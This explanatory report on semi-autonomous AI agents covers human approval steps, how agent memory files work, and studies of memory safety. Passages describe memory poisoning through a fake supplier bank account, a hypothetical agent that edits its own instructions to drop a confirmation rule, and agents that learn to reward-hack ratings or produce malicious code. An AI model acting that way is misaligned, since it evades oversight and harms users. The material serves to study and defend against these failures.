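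### Approving plans and approving single actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the work in terms the user understands, while a permission request may contain only a technical command. Plans also arrive less often and appear before the agent has made any changes.

People may reject a plan because they prefer another design or have remembered a missing requirement, so the difference doesn't show that they are 13 times better at spotting danger in plans. Approval rates also vary by product. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a deployment of HULA, where engineers approve a list of planned file changes before the agent writes code. They approved 82% of the plans HULA successfully generated. *Waypoint* adds that an approval doesn't show how carefully anyone read the plan.

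Plan review and action review catch different mistakes. A clerk who reads the plan "pay all overdue invoices from Hartmann Paper" can object that one of them is in dispute, but can't tell whether the agent will later select the wrong bank account. That error shows up only in the payment. Likewise, a plan to "delete old branches" could have looked sensible to the user whose agent deleted branches on a shared server.

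In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. That assumption is risky because the agent may change course when it meets an obstacle. *Waypoint* notes that a list of steps also doesn't show which steps rest on guesses. It recommends that plans state their assumptions and the criteria for accepting the finished work.

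Some products combine the two levels. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks the user to approve its plan and, later, the finished code changes. Codex can act inside a sandbox without asking, and request approval only when an action would reach outside it. Under both arrangements, people make fewer decisions and have something substantial to judge in each one. The invoice assistant could similarly ask the clerk to approve the list of invoices to pay, and then to confirm any payment to a bank account that the firm has not used before.

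### Keeping reviewers attentive

Even a well-placed approval step depends on the reviewer's attention and skill. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI agents weakens both. They draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" (1983), that as a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared to intervene when it fails. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, so the size of the effect for agents is uncertain.

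Employers and developers could combine several proposed measures. A reviewer could record a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, which makes it harder to simply agree. An agent could group related actions so that a person reviews them together. Employers could limit the length of review shifts and assign reviews to people who don't benefit from a quick approval.

They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment used essentially this method. A firm could repeat it on its own staff with harmless test prompts to get a more relevant figure than 13.6%. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge employees' performance.

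In a field study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the task repetitive and were unsure whether their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, but they were still unsure whether their feedback mattered. The sample was small, and the tutors reviewed conversations afterwards instead of approving actions, but their experience suggests that a better interface can't fully make up for work that seems to have no effect.

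### Is an agent approved by another model still semi-autonomous?

Claude Code in an ordinary session is reactive because a person starts it. But a firm could attach the same kind of classifier to a monitor that starts work by itself. If an invoice monitor detects a bill from Hartmann Paper and a classifier approves the payment, the system is autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, because the classifier is a safety check inside the system and no person approved the payment.

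On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent with such a monitor would fall between L4 and L5. Like an L4 agent, it contacts a person when it is repeatedly blocked, but it doesn't necessarily do so before a consequential action.

One objection is that this definition favours form over safety. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and a classifier catches 89%, a firm that insists on human approval may choose the weaker check. Faas and colleagues report a related argument from Baum and Laux that a person who must approve every output is one step in the process. If that person approves as a matter of routine, the step provides no oversight.

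However, approval also shows whether someone with authority wants the action. The clerk may know that the firm is disputing Hartmann Paper's bill, or that the manager has promised to pay it early. A classifier has to infer this from the messages it can read, and the March results suggest that it fails most often at judging consent. The clerk can also answer for the decision. These are reasons to keep requiring a person's approval for payments, even where a classifier is better at recognising a destructive command.

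A firm can use both by adding an "ask" rule for payments and leaving routine actions to the classifier. The monitor would then be semi-autonomous for payments and autonomous for the rest. Yan's third group shows the limits of such rules. Participants wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 133 of 199. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked about every action, yet reported feeling just as much in control.

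In that experiment, a "never" rule for private data would have blocked every unwanted access without stopping any necessary work, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. A firm whose invoice assistant has no reason to change a supplier's bank details could likewise forbid that action, and use "ask" rules only for payments that a clerk has the time and information to check.

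## How an agent remembers without retraining

Because a learning agent's weights stay fixed, a clerk's correction can affect later sessions only if the harness puts it back into the context.

Leaving aside the randomness in how a model picks its words:

output = f(weights, context)

Memory changes an agent's context, whereas training changes its weights. If the harness adds the line "Book Hartmann Paper's delivery charges under transport" to the context, an agent that used to book them under office supplies will probably stop doing so.

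*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, gives a general formula for this. An agent has weights θ and stored state s, such as notes and skills. An experience e updates one or both of them. If the weights are fixed, the update U changes only the stored state:

U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′)

Anything in the new state s′, such as a note saved to disk, affects the next output only if the harness puts it into the context.

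### OpenClaw's memory files

OpenClaw, a personal agent, keeps most of its memory in plain text files in a folder called the workspace. The table draws on OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* and *Memory overview*.

| File or store | What it holds | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions | In every session |
| USER.md | The user's current preferences, written as commands | At the start of a session |
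| MEMORY.md | Selected long-term facts and decisions | At the start of a private session |
| Daily notes | Detailed observations, one file per day | When a search finds them; the latest two days also load after the user resets the conversation |
| Transcripts | Past conversations | Through search, if the user has switched on indexing |
| DREAMS.md | A log of changes to long-term memory | Never; it is for people to read |

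According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the harness inserts the instruction and long-term files into the system prompt (the standing text at the start of the context) on the first turn of a new session. It resends the context with every query, so the model receives the instructions on every turn.

The files on disk can differ from what the model receives. If MEMORY.md grows past its size limit, OpenClaw leaves the file intact but cuts the copy that goes into the context. A supervisor who opens the file may read a rule that the model never received. A command shows the sizes of the file and the copy, and whether OpenClaw has cut anything.

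### Following one correction

Suppose the clerk tells the agent on Monday that Hartmann Paper's delivery charges belong under transport. The correction takes effect at once because it is in the conversation. To affect later sessions, it has to go through a longer cycle:

1. **Writing.** The agent adds the correction to Monday's daily note. Before the harness compacts a long conversation, it also runs a hidden turn that reminds the model to save anything important. This turn can only add new text to the daily note.
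2. **Storing.** The harness indexes the note and labels its origin as the owner, the agent, untrusted outside content or the system. A scheduled background process called "dreaming" may later copy the correction into MEMORY.md.
3. **Retrieving.** If the correction is still in the daily notes on Friday, the agent has to search for it. If it has reached MEMORY.md, no search is necessary.
4. **Inserting.** The harness puts the search result or the long-term file into Friday's context, and the model books the charge under transport.
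5. **Revising.** When the firm reorganises its accounts, the new rule should replace the old one, so that the model doesn't receive two conflicting rules.
6. **Deleting.** If the correction was wrong, someone has to remove it and everything the agent derived from it.

The correction might not reach MEMORY.md. Dreaming ranks notes by signals such as how often searches have returned them, how varied those searches were and whether the subject came up on several days. A note must pass every threshold to be added to the file. A correction that the clerk gives once, about a monthly charge, may not qualify. The clerk can avoid this by asking the agent to save the correction directly to long-term memory.

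For notes that qualify, a model proposes which entries to merge and which to retire. The harness rejects a rewrite that is too long or loses too many existing entries. It keeps the previous version and logs a summary of each change in DREAMS.md.

Search favours recent notes. OpenClaw multiplies a note's relevance by an importance weight and by a factor that halves every 30 days:

score = relevance × importance × 2^(−days/30)

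After 90 days, a note has one-eighth of its original score. A correction needed only when the firm closes its books each year could easily rank below newer, less useful notes.

The correction also may not apply in every conversation. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the default instructions for a new agent, restricts MEMORY.md to private chats with the owner. This protects the owner's privacy, but the agent may repeat its old mistake when a colleague asks it to book an invoice in a group chat.

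Products also differ in when a saved note takes effect. OpenClaw can refresh its long-term files during a session. In Hermes, another agent, a saved note enters the system prompt only from the next session, according to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*

### An agent that edits its own instructions

OpenClaw's template instructs the agent to record lessons in AGENTS.md or in the relevant skill, a file that describes how to do a task. The agent can therefore change the instructions it receives in every later session. OpenClaw's own *Memory architecture* contradicts this by listing the instruction files as written only by humans. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the Bau Lab research group's account of the agents it runs, describes files that the agent can "read, edit, and extend". The human-only rule is only a convention unless the operator makes AGENTS.md read-only.

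The same file contains safety rules, such as one to confirm destructive actions that the user did not request. Suppose an agent notices that the clerk always agrees to its clean-ups, so it shortens that rule to save time. The weaker version would then load in every later session, and the agent could have made the change without an approval prompt.

Like Anthropic, OpenClaw warns that memory "does not enforce policy", and it directs users to approval settings and sandboxes for firm limits.

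### Facts, episodes and procedures

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from psychology for three kinds of long-term memory. The failures in the last column come from *Always-On Agents*, the survey of agents whose behaviour depends on stored state.

| Kind of memory | What it stores | Invoice example | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Particular events and their outcomes | "On 3 March the clerk rejected the Hartmann draft" | Irrelevant detail, leaks of private information |
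| Semantic | Stable facts and concepts | "Hartmann Paper charges for delivery separately" | Outdated or contradictory facts |
| Procedural | Reusable skills and routines | Steps for matching an invoice to a purchase order | Reuse in a situation that the procedure doesn't fit |

Agents often derive facts and procedures from episodes. After three rejected drafts, an agent might record a general rule about delivery charges and add a step to its invoice routine. An error in one episode can then persist in both the rule and the routine.

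Two systems from 2023 established this way of learning without retraining. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Cassano and colleagues had an agent attempt a task, receive feedback and write a short explanation of what went wrong, which it read before its next attempt. These explanations mostly helped the agent retry the same task.

Wang, Xie and colleagues built *Voyager*, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, to carry skills over to new tasks. It wrote a program for each skill, tested it in the game and stored it in a library if it worked. Later programs could call earlier ones, so a program for making a tool could reuse one for collecting wood. Voyager could also use its library in a new game world. It did all this without changing the language model's weights.

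### How well agents use what they remember

Many older benchmarks test memory by asking questions about long conversations. An agent can pass them and still fail to use what it remembers when it acts. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MemoryArena, which tests whether agents can both remember information and act on it. It contains 701 tasks, each divided into sessions that depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent buys a television in one session and must later choose a stand that fits it.

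Researchers tested one small OpenAI model with three kinds of memory. The first kept the whole history in the model's context. The second used one of five memory systems to condense or organise the history. The third used one of four retrieval systems to search stored records for relevant passages. The table shows the share of tasks completed, with ranges across systems.

| Memory | Shopping | Group travel | Web search | Maths | Physics | Average |
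|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% | 16% |
| Memory systems | 0% | 0% | 10–24% | 11–19% | 25–45% | 12–14% |
| Retrieval systems | 0% | 0% | 4–28% | 18–25% | 40–60% | 17–20% |

Added memory helped most in web search, where the record of a single session could exceed 120,000 tokens. He et al. also report gains in formal reasoning (maths and physics), but only some retrieval systems improved on the full history, and all five memory systems did worse. There were only 20 physics tasks, so one task changes the physics score by five percentage points.

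One shopping task shows how retrieval can fail. The agent had bought a compact soundbar, and the rules required an adjustable wall mount for it. A keyword search returned the rules but not the soundbar's details, so the agent bought a flat mount. With the full history, the same model chose correctly.

Better retrieval would solve only part of the problem. He et al. gave the model the correct results of earlier sessions and short summaries of how to proceed. Completion rose by 16 points in maths, but by only 5 in web search and travel and less than 2 in shopping. In travel planning with the full history available, the model met 48% of requirements that depended on no earlier choice, but only 15% of those at the end of a chain of four. These models are well behind today's best, so the distinction between finding information and using it is more informative about current agents than the scores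 are.

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found the same problem in a pilot study, where agents with the correct fact in their context failed to act on it 45% to 53% of the time. OpenClaw cites research in which models stopped applying a stated preference after a few turns, and repeating the preference near the request worked better than more elaborate retrieval. OpenClaw therefore lets a long-term note carry trigger phrases, such as "Hartmann invoice". When a message closely matches one, the harness inserts the note again for that turn.

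Memory can help with recurring mistakes. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM (2026) extracted one to three lessons from each of an agent's past runs and merged them into guidelines. The lessons covered errors such as reading only part of a long list of results. With all 191 guidelines, DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion rate rose by 9.5 percentage points on AppWorld, a test that uses simulated apps. They found that a strong model kept improving as they added guidelines, and concluded that the right amount of memory depends on the model. A guideline about reading long lists applies to many tasks, whereas MemoryArena often requires a particular detail from one earlier session.

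*Continual Learning Exam* tests newer models on professional work. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The weights stay fixed, while the harness keeps notes and skills from task to task. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks.

The first figure looks worse than it is because an agent that fails level two also gets no credit for levels three to five. If an agent has the same chance p of passing each level it reaches, it finishes a task with probability p⁵. With p at 0.75, it would finish about 24% of tasks and pass 46% of levels, which is close to the actual results. So the system may have passed about three-quarters of the levels it attempted. The scores reflect both general ability and learning, so they don't show how much the saved notes contributed.

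### Text or weights

A developer could instead train the clerk's correction into the model's weights. The agent would then not have to search for it or keep it in its context, but a supervisor would lose several means of control.

| | Text memory | Weight update |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a lesson | Open the file | No direct way to read it |
| Correcting a lesson | Edit the line | Train again and test for side effects |
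| Removing one lesson | Delete the line and search for copies | Difficult to isolate from other knowledge |
| Undoing recent changes | Restore an earlier version of the file | Restore earlier weights, losing everything learned since |

Training on new material can also damage old knowledge. *Continual Learning Exam* traces this problem to research from 1989, in which successive updates to a neural network overwrote what it had learned. Adding a line to a file leaves the other lines intact, although the new line can conflict with an old one.

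Memory kept as text can be more accurate than memory kept in learned parameters. *RPMem* (2026) stores information about a user in learned parameters instead of notes. As the gap between a stated preference and the related question grew, its accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.8%, while that of LightMem, a rival memory system, fell from 81.3% to 73.5%. RPMem therefore led by only 1.3 percentage points over the longest gaps, and a firm that needs to inspect and correct its agent would give up a good deal of control for that small advantage.

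Text memory has limits too. A supervisor who reads a note still can't tell whether the model will follow it. OpenClaw's search index also stores embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, which a person can't usefully read. People are less likely to check notes as they pile up, and nobody could review those of hundreds of millions of users by hand. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company replaced ChatGPT's system for summarising memories partly because some memories were outdated or incorrect.

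### What survives deletion

Suppose the clerk's correction was wrong and the firm wants to remove it. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* describes a "forget" command that works on whole sessions instead of single facts. An administrator selects Monday's session and previews the result. The command then removes the long-term entries OpenClaw has traced to that session, along with their index records and earlier saved versions. It also marks the session so that dreaming won't process it again.

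This can delete too much. If dreaming merged Monday's correction with a valid one from Tuesday, the command removes the whole entry. It can also delete too little, because several kinds of copy may survive:

- the original transcript
- paraphrases that OpenClaw did not trace
- notes that the agent or a person wrote directly into a file
- backups and exports
- copies held by other agents

The third kind matters most for the Hartmann correction. If the agent followed its template and added the lesson to AGENTS.md or an invoice skill, the wrong rule could keep loading after the firm had "forgotten" Monday's session. OpenClaw reports some direct edits for review but can't track them all. According to OpenClaw, its records of forgotten sessions also don't prove that the stored data was physically erased.

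OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* recommends backing up the workspace in a private Git repository, which records each saved version of a file. If the agent damages its instructions, the owner can restore an earlier version. But this also makes information harder to erase, because a bank account number deleted from the current file remains in the history.

Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier version doesn't undo actions the agent took while relying on a bad note, and it can cause new errors. *Always-On Agents* cites work on agents that repeat an action after a restart because they generate a slightly different request, which the outside system treats as new. If a firm restores Tuesday's memory after the agent makes a payment on Wednesday, the agent may have no record of the payment and send it again. To prevent this, the firm would need a payment ledger outside the agent's memory.

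Researchers have studied how to remove and repair memories much less than how to use them. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 dealt with retrieval and 200 with writing, but only 66 with forgetting and 27 with rollback.

### Five rules for stored state

*Always-On Agents* proposes five invariants, which are conditions that should hold whenever an agent writes, changes, uses or deletes stored information. An agent that forgets everything after each session meets them automatically.

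| Invariant | What it requires | How an invoice assistant could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority monotonicity | A record may influence an action only while a current permission covers it. Permission may narrow but never silently widen again | It relies on a clerk's temporary right to approve payments after the manager has returned |
| Scope non-expansion | No change may silently extend a record to other people, tasks or tools | It merges several notes and applies Hartmann Paper's rule to every supplier |
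| Deletion propagation | Deleting a record must also remove summaries, embeddings and other copies derived from it | It deletes a rule from MEMORY.md but keeps it in an invoice skill |
| Provenance preservation | A shortened record must keep enough of its history for someone to check its source | It stores a new bank account number without noting that it came from an unverified email |
| Rollback traceability | Every action must link back to the records that justified it | It can't identify which payments relied on a note that turned out to be false |

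OpenClaw partly preserves provenance. The model can't change the origin labels by writing text, and dreaming never promotes content labelled as untrusted. However, the harness marks a turn as untrusted only when a tool reports that its result came from the network. Reading a local file doesn't trigger this, so if someone has saved a supplier's PDF to disk, the agent's notes about it may carry the more trusted "agent" label.

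The deletion command only partly meets the third invariant, because copies survive. Rollback traceability needs another kind of record, one that links a memory to the payments it influenced so that a firm can repair mistakes. OpenClaw's lineage data link a memory to the session that produced it. The harness could log which notes were in the context when the agent proposed each payment. That would give the firm a list of payments to check, although a note's presence in the context doesn't prove that the model used it.

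## Does accumulated memory make an agent less safe?

A firm might test its invoice assistant in January, find nothing wrong and connect it to live accounts. By June the assistant's weights are unchanged, but it has stored hundreds of notes about suppliers, colleagues and past corrections. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary notes like these make an agent less safe as they accumulate. The paper calls this effect "temporal memory contamination", and it can occur without an attacker.

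One of their examples is an office assistant at a medical practice. Over several months, it stores notes about one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's history of heart disease. Another diabetic patient then asks about medication, and the assistant retrieves the first patient's notes and repeats details from them in its reply. The notes are accurate and the question is innocent, but the reply discloses the first patient's private information.

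### Why a rising count of violations proves little

An obvious test is to give an agent a stream of messages and count its violations over time, such as replies that leak private information, make promises the agent has no authority to make, or contradict established facts. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tried this with the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The mailbox contained 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001.

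The agent's violations rose over those months, but so did those of the same model without memory. As the company's crisis approached, people sent more email about more sensitive subjects, which gave both agents more opportunities to write something unsafe. The graph also showed a cumulative total, which can never fall. The agents with memory committed more violations than the one without, so memory probably had some effect, but the comparison can't show whether that effect grew.

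The same problem affects part of *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models misleading memories and three rounds of tasks. In tasks that used office tools, Qwen3-32B behaved unsafely in 77% of cases in the first round and 89% in the third. Without memory, its rate rose from 78% to 89%. Memory therefore made almost no difference, and the later tasks were probably harder.

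### Fixed questions and frozen memories

To separate the effect of memory from changes in the incoming mail, Al-Tawaha and colleagues designed a "trigger-probe protocol":

1. They reset the agent and replay the first ℓ messages of a stream, so that the agent builds up its memory.
2. They freeze a snapshot of that memory and ask the agent 40 fixed test questions, called probes. The snapshot is read-only, so the questions never become memories themselves.
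3. They ask the same model the same questions without any memory.
4. They count a violation as memory-induced if it comes from the retrieved notes and the model without memory avoids it.
5. They repeat the test with a memory built from 200 more messages.

For a memory design a, the result at each length is

q_a(ℓ) = probes with a memory-induced violation / all probes

The questions are the same at every memory length, so a change in the mail can't explain an increase in q, the share of questions that lead to a violation. This happens when the agent retrieves something that could lead to an unsafe reply and then uses it in one. If it retrieves such material for 60% of questions and misuses it half the time, q is 30%. A longer memory can raise the retrieval rate, and therefore q, even if the agent still misuses the material half the time.

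The researchers compared eight memory designs on two artificial streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar's office, and on real Enron mail. The rate generally rose with memory length, but how much it rose varied widely between designs. On the artificial streams, it reached roughly 30% to 50% for designs that keep notes for a long time and search them widely, including one that retrieves the most similar notes regardless of age. With a short-term memory, which keeps only a fixed number of recent messages, the rate stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%. On the Enron mail, the rates were lower, around 5% to 15%, though the designs ranked in the same order.

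The true rates are probably lower, because the language model that judged the replies raised many false alarms. People checked 855 pairs of replies. The model had flagged all 81 memory-induced violations they identified, but also 80 replies they considered acceptable. If half of all flagged cases were false alarms, a rate of 30% to 50% would fall to 15% to 25%. On the registrar stream, about 70% of the flagged cases were false alarms. Some of the examples the researchers present as clear violations are also debatable. In one, the assistant named a course from a stored email, apparently from the same student, and many people would call that useful memory.

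Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the rate equally at every length and so can't create an upward trend. That is plausible for most of the errors, but the judge sometimes mistook a person's own data for someone else's, and a longer memory contains more data to confuse in this way. The evidence that the rate increases on the artificial streams is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it increases.

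### What goes wrong as notes accumulate

The researchers also shuffled the messages to see whether order mattered. When they reordered blocks of 50 messages, the rate still rose with memory length. When they shuffled every message individually, the rate still rose clearly for several designs but dropped substantially for MemTree, which organises notes in a tree of summaries. For most designs, then, the content of the messages mattered more than their order.

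The office assistants failed in three recurring ways. In cross-context leakage, an assistant used one person's information in a reply to another. In one apparent case, it told a student close to graduation that she had 75 credits left, probably because it had subtracted another student's 45 transfer credits from the 120 needed for a degree. Assistants also treated old notes as current, such as by giving a student a graduation date from an abandoned plan. Finally, summaries could merge details from separate cases into a statement that appeared in none of the original messages. Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to have higher violation rates than those that retrieved the original text.

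A second experiment used OpenClaw and a similar platform called SecLaw, where agents can read files and run commands. In each of 20 tasks, the agent had earlier written itself an unsafe note, such as a system-check procedure that exposed passwords. The researchers kept that note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated developer conversations to the memory. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform they tested.

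GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% (two of 20 tasks) on OpenClaw and reached 30% (six of 20) on SecLaw. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. None of the agents pointed out the danger. These results are few, but they don't depend on a judge's opinion, because ordinary software searched the output for the exact passwords. The researchers suggest that a longer memory draws the model's attention away from safety cues, and that routine work with passwords makes exposing them seem normal, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

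### Hostile content placed in memory

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an agent to save false or malicious content. A supplier's email might say that Hartmann Paper has a new bank account. If the assistant saves this as a fact, it could send a payment there a month later, when the email is no longer in its context. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes this persistence as the main difference from ordinary prompt injection, whose effects end when the session is reset. In the paper's tests of the agent Hermes, the built-in security scanner stopped almost none of the attacks that used the agent's own process for saving what it had learned.

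A larger memory can weaken this kind of attack. *MemPoison* (2026) tested two memory systems with 50, 200 and 500 stored records. Poisoned records corrupted the agents' behaviour 11 to 25 percentage points less often with 500 records than with 50, probably because the agents retrieved them less often. But the rate was still 39% to 44% with 500 records, and the agents' accuracy on clean cases fell by 1 to 8 points because useful records also became harder to find.

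### Harmless notes used in the wrong setting

An accurate note can also cause harm. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied how notes about a user's personal life affect the settings an agent chooses in professional software. In one scenario, the agent has a note that the user likes to skim novels, and it picks a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue. Similarly, an invoice assistant might choose a cheaper, weaker fraud check because a clerk always books the cheapest flights.

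They tested eight models on 105 such scenarios and compared notes that expressed a trait, such as impatience or thrift, with equally long notes that didn't. The models changed 5% to 12% of the critical settings for the worse with the neutral notes, and 38% to 83% with the notes that expressed a trait. This control shows that the content of the notes caused the harm, rather than the mere presence of a memory.

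These are worst-case figures, because a language model wrote the scenarios and repeatedly revised them to make the effect as large as possible. As a result, the notes and settings often shared words such as "quick". When the researchers swapped in notes written for other scenarios, the effect was 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% as large for GPT-5.4. They also scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 10% as having settings open to this kind of influence. In follow-up tests designed to provoke the effect, it appeared in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged tools.

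### A user's claim becomes a fact

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent also saves the user's mistaken claim in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. In one of their tasks, a user insists that throwing things away is never right and recommends a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent notes this as the user's preference. In a new session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the agent tells the client to catalogue everything. The note may accurately record what the user thinks, but the agent uses it as expert advice. Mao and colleagues call this "persistent sycophancy".

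The experiment covered 16 models on two agent platforms, Hermes and OpenClaw, with 1,600 tasks for each combination of model and platform. Each task had a five-turn conversation containing the claim, followed by three neutral questions in a new session. Only the agent's own notes carried over. The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of cases where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it had not. The second figure is well above zero because a model can side with the claim when answering a related question, even without a saved note.

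The agents chose what to save, so this comparison isn't a randomised experiment. A model that readily accepts a claim may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it later. The difference fell from 32.5 to 28.4 percentage points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, and it was 25.3 points within the same combination of model and platform. Differences between tasks and models explain some of the gap, but most of it remained.

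In 38.8% of runs, the agent wrote the claim into its note with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a background fact. In 25%, it left out who had made the claim. An agent that reads the note in a later session then has no indication that the statement needs checking.

Newer models failed much less often overall. With Hermes, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. The latest models from four companies failed 40.8% of the time with a saved claim and 16.8% without one, compared with 75.9% and 47.3% for their predecessors. A saved claim now multiplies the risk of failure by 2.4, up from 1.6, but the gap has narrowed slightly, from 28.6 to 24.0 percentage points.

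A language model scored these answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 counted as a failure. In a check of 50 tasks, its scores were within one point of a person's for 88% of answers, but one point can turn a pass into a failure. The exact rates are therefore less certain than the differences between them.

### Lessons that reward success over caution

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its successes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent tries to improve itself. They studied changes to memory, weights, tools and workflows. In one memory experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B solved ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies that worked. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code.

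The agent refused 99.4% of the requests before it had these notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The notes also raised its success rate on a sample of 50 ordinary coding tasks from 46% to 60%, so a firm that measured only performance would have missed the decline in safety. The experiment doesn't show exactly why refusals fell, because it had no condition with equally long, neutral notes. Simply adding a lot of text about coding may have made the model less likely to refuse.

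In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which customers gave high ratings to harmful shortcuts. They call the resulting behaviour "deployment-time reward hacking" because the agent pursues a high rating at the expense of what the rating was meant to measure. In one case, a medical agent told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply because reassurance had earned better ratings than sending people to hospital.

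In one run of the 40 cases with the records, unsafe responses ranged from 14 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the seven models gave an unsafe response without the records. The researchers designed the records to mislead, so these figures measure how easily a model follows a bad precedent, not how often real ratings create one.

In another experiment, a customer service agent built its own memory over 100 simulated conversations and was tested with ten questions after every ten conversations. Its safety was stable until conversation 60, then collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. This is one simulated history, but it shows that a single episode can change an agent's behaviour more than dozens of routine ones.

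Results from Xie and colleagues also suggest that rewards matter more than accumulation. They asked nine models 108 questions about subjects such as health and money, and added each model's answers to its memory between rounds. The average rate of unsafe answers barely changed over three rounds, from 76% to 75%. When a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers, the average rose from 76% to 86%. Both conditions used the same questions, so harder questions can't explain the difference.

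An invoice assistant could learn this way if a clerk thanks it for fast payments and complains whenever it stops to confirm a bank account. Each comment is reasonable, but together they could teach the assistant to skip the check that would catch fraud.

### Restoring the agent's description of itself

If an agent becomes too hasty, its owner might restore the original version of the file that describes how it should behave. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether this works. The original file told the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty, while an edited version told it to be decisive and avoid caveats. During a training phase with the edited version, users repeatedly asked for fast, confident answers, and the agent could save these preferences.

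Tallam then gave the agent five tasks, including deciding how to handle a suspicious payment. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the responses, and GPT-4.1 scored them from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Self-description | Saved preferences for speed | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | No | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Decisive | No | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
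| Edited, with memory | Decisive | Yes | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Restored | Careful | Yes | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Restoring the original description removed only part of the change. The share of the shift towards a decisive style that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

By the same calculation, 94% of the loss in thoroughness remained. An owner who read only the agent's self-description would have thought it was careful, but its answers were still hasty.

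The experiment used only five tasks and one family of models, so the exact ratios mean little. It also had no condition in which an agent collected the same preferences under the careful description from the start. We therefore can't tell whether the temporary edit had any lasting effect or the agent was just following notes in which users had asked for speed. In either case, restoring one file isn't enough if other notes still lead the agent to act less carefully.

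### Which safeguards helped

Researchers have tested several ways to limit these effects. Lower percentages in the table are better, but the rows are not comparable with each other because the tests measured different failures.

| Safeguard | Test | No memory, or claim not saved | Memory without safeguard | Memory with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt saying memories are "for reference only" | Harmful code, Shao and colleagues | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
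| The same prompt | Harmful shortcuts, Shao and colleagues | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| General safety prompt | First-round questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Xie and colleagues | 27.3% | 67.0% | 46.0% |
| Tools to correct memories and search the web | The same questions and model | 27.3% | 67.0% | 19.0% |
| User asks the agent twice to correct its note | MiniMax-M3 on Hermes, Mao and colleagues | 30.0% | 35.3% | 29.9% |
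| Strong instruction not to save the claim | The same model and platform | 30.0% | 35.3% | 29.3% |

The prompts made agents with memory safer, but still much less safe than agents without it. The coding agent solved the same share of 50 ordinary tasks with the "for reference only" prompt as without it.

The correction tool looks more effective, but its web search probably also gave Gemini facts it lacked. Gemini did better with the tool than with no memory at all, and removing bad notes can't explain that. Across all nine models, the tools reduced the average rate from 76% to 38%, compared with 56% for the safety prompt. In the office-tool tasks, where agents had no web search, the correction tool reduced the rate only from 76% to 69%.

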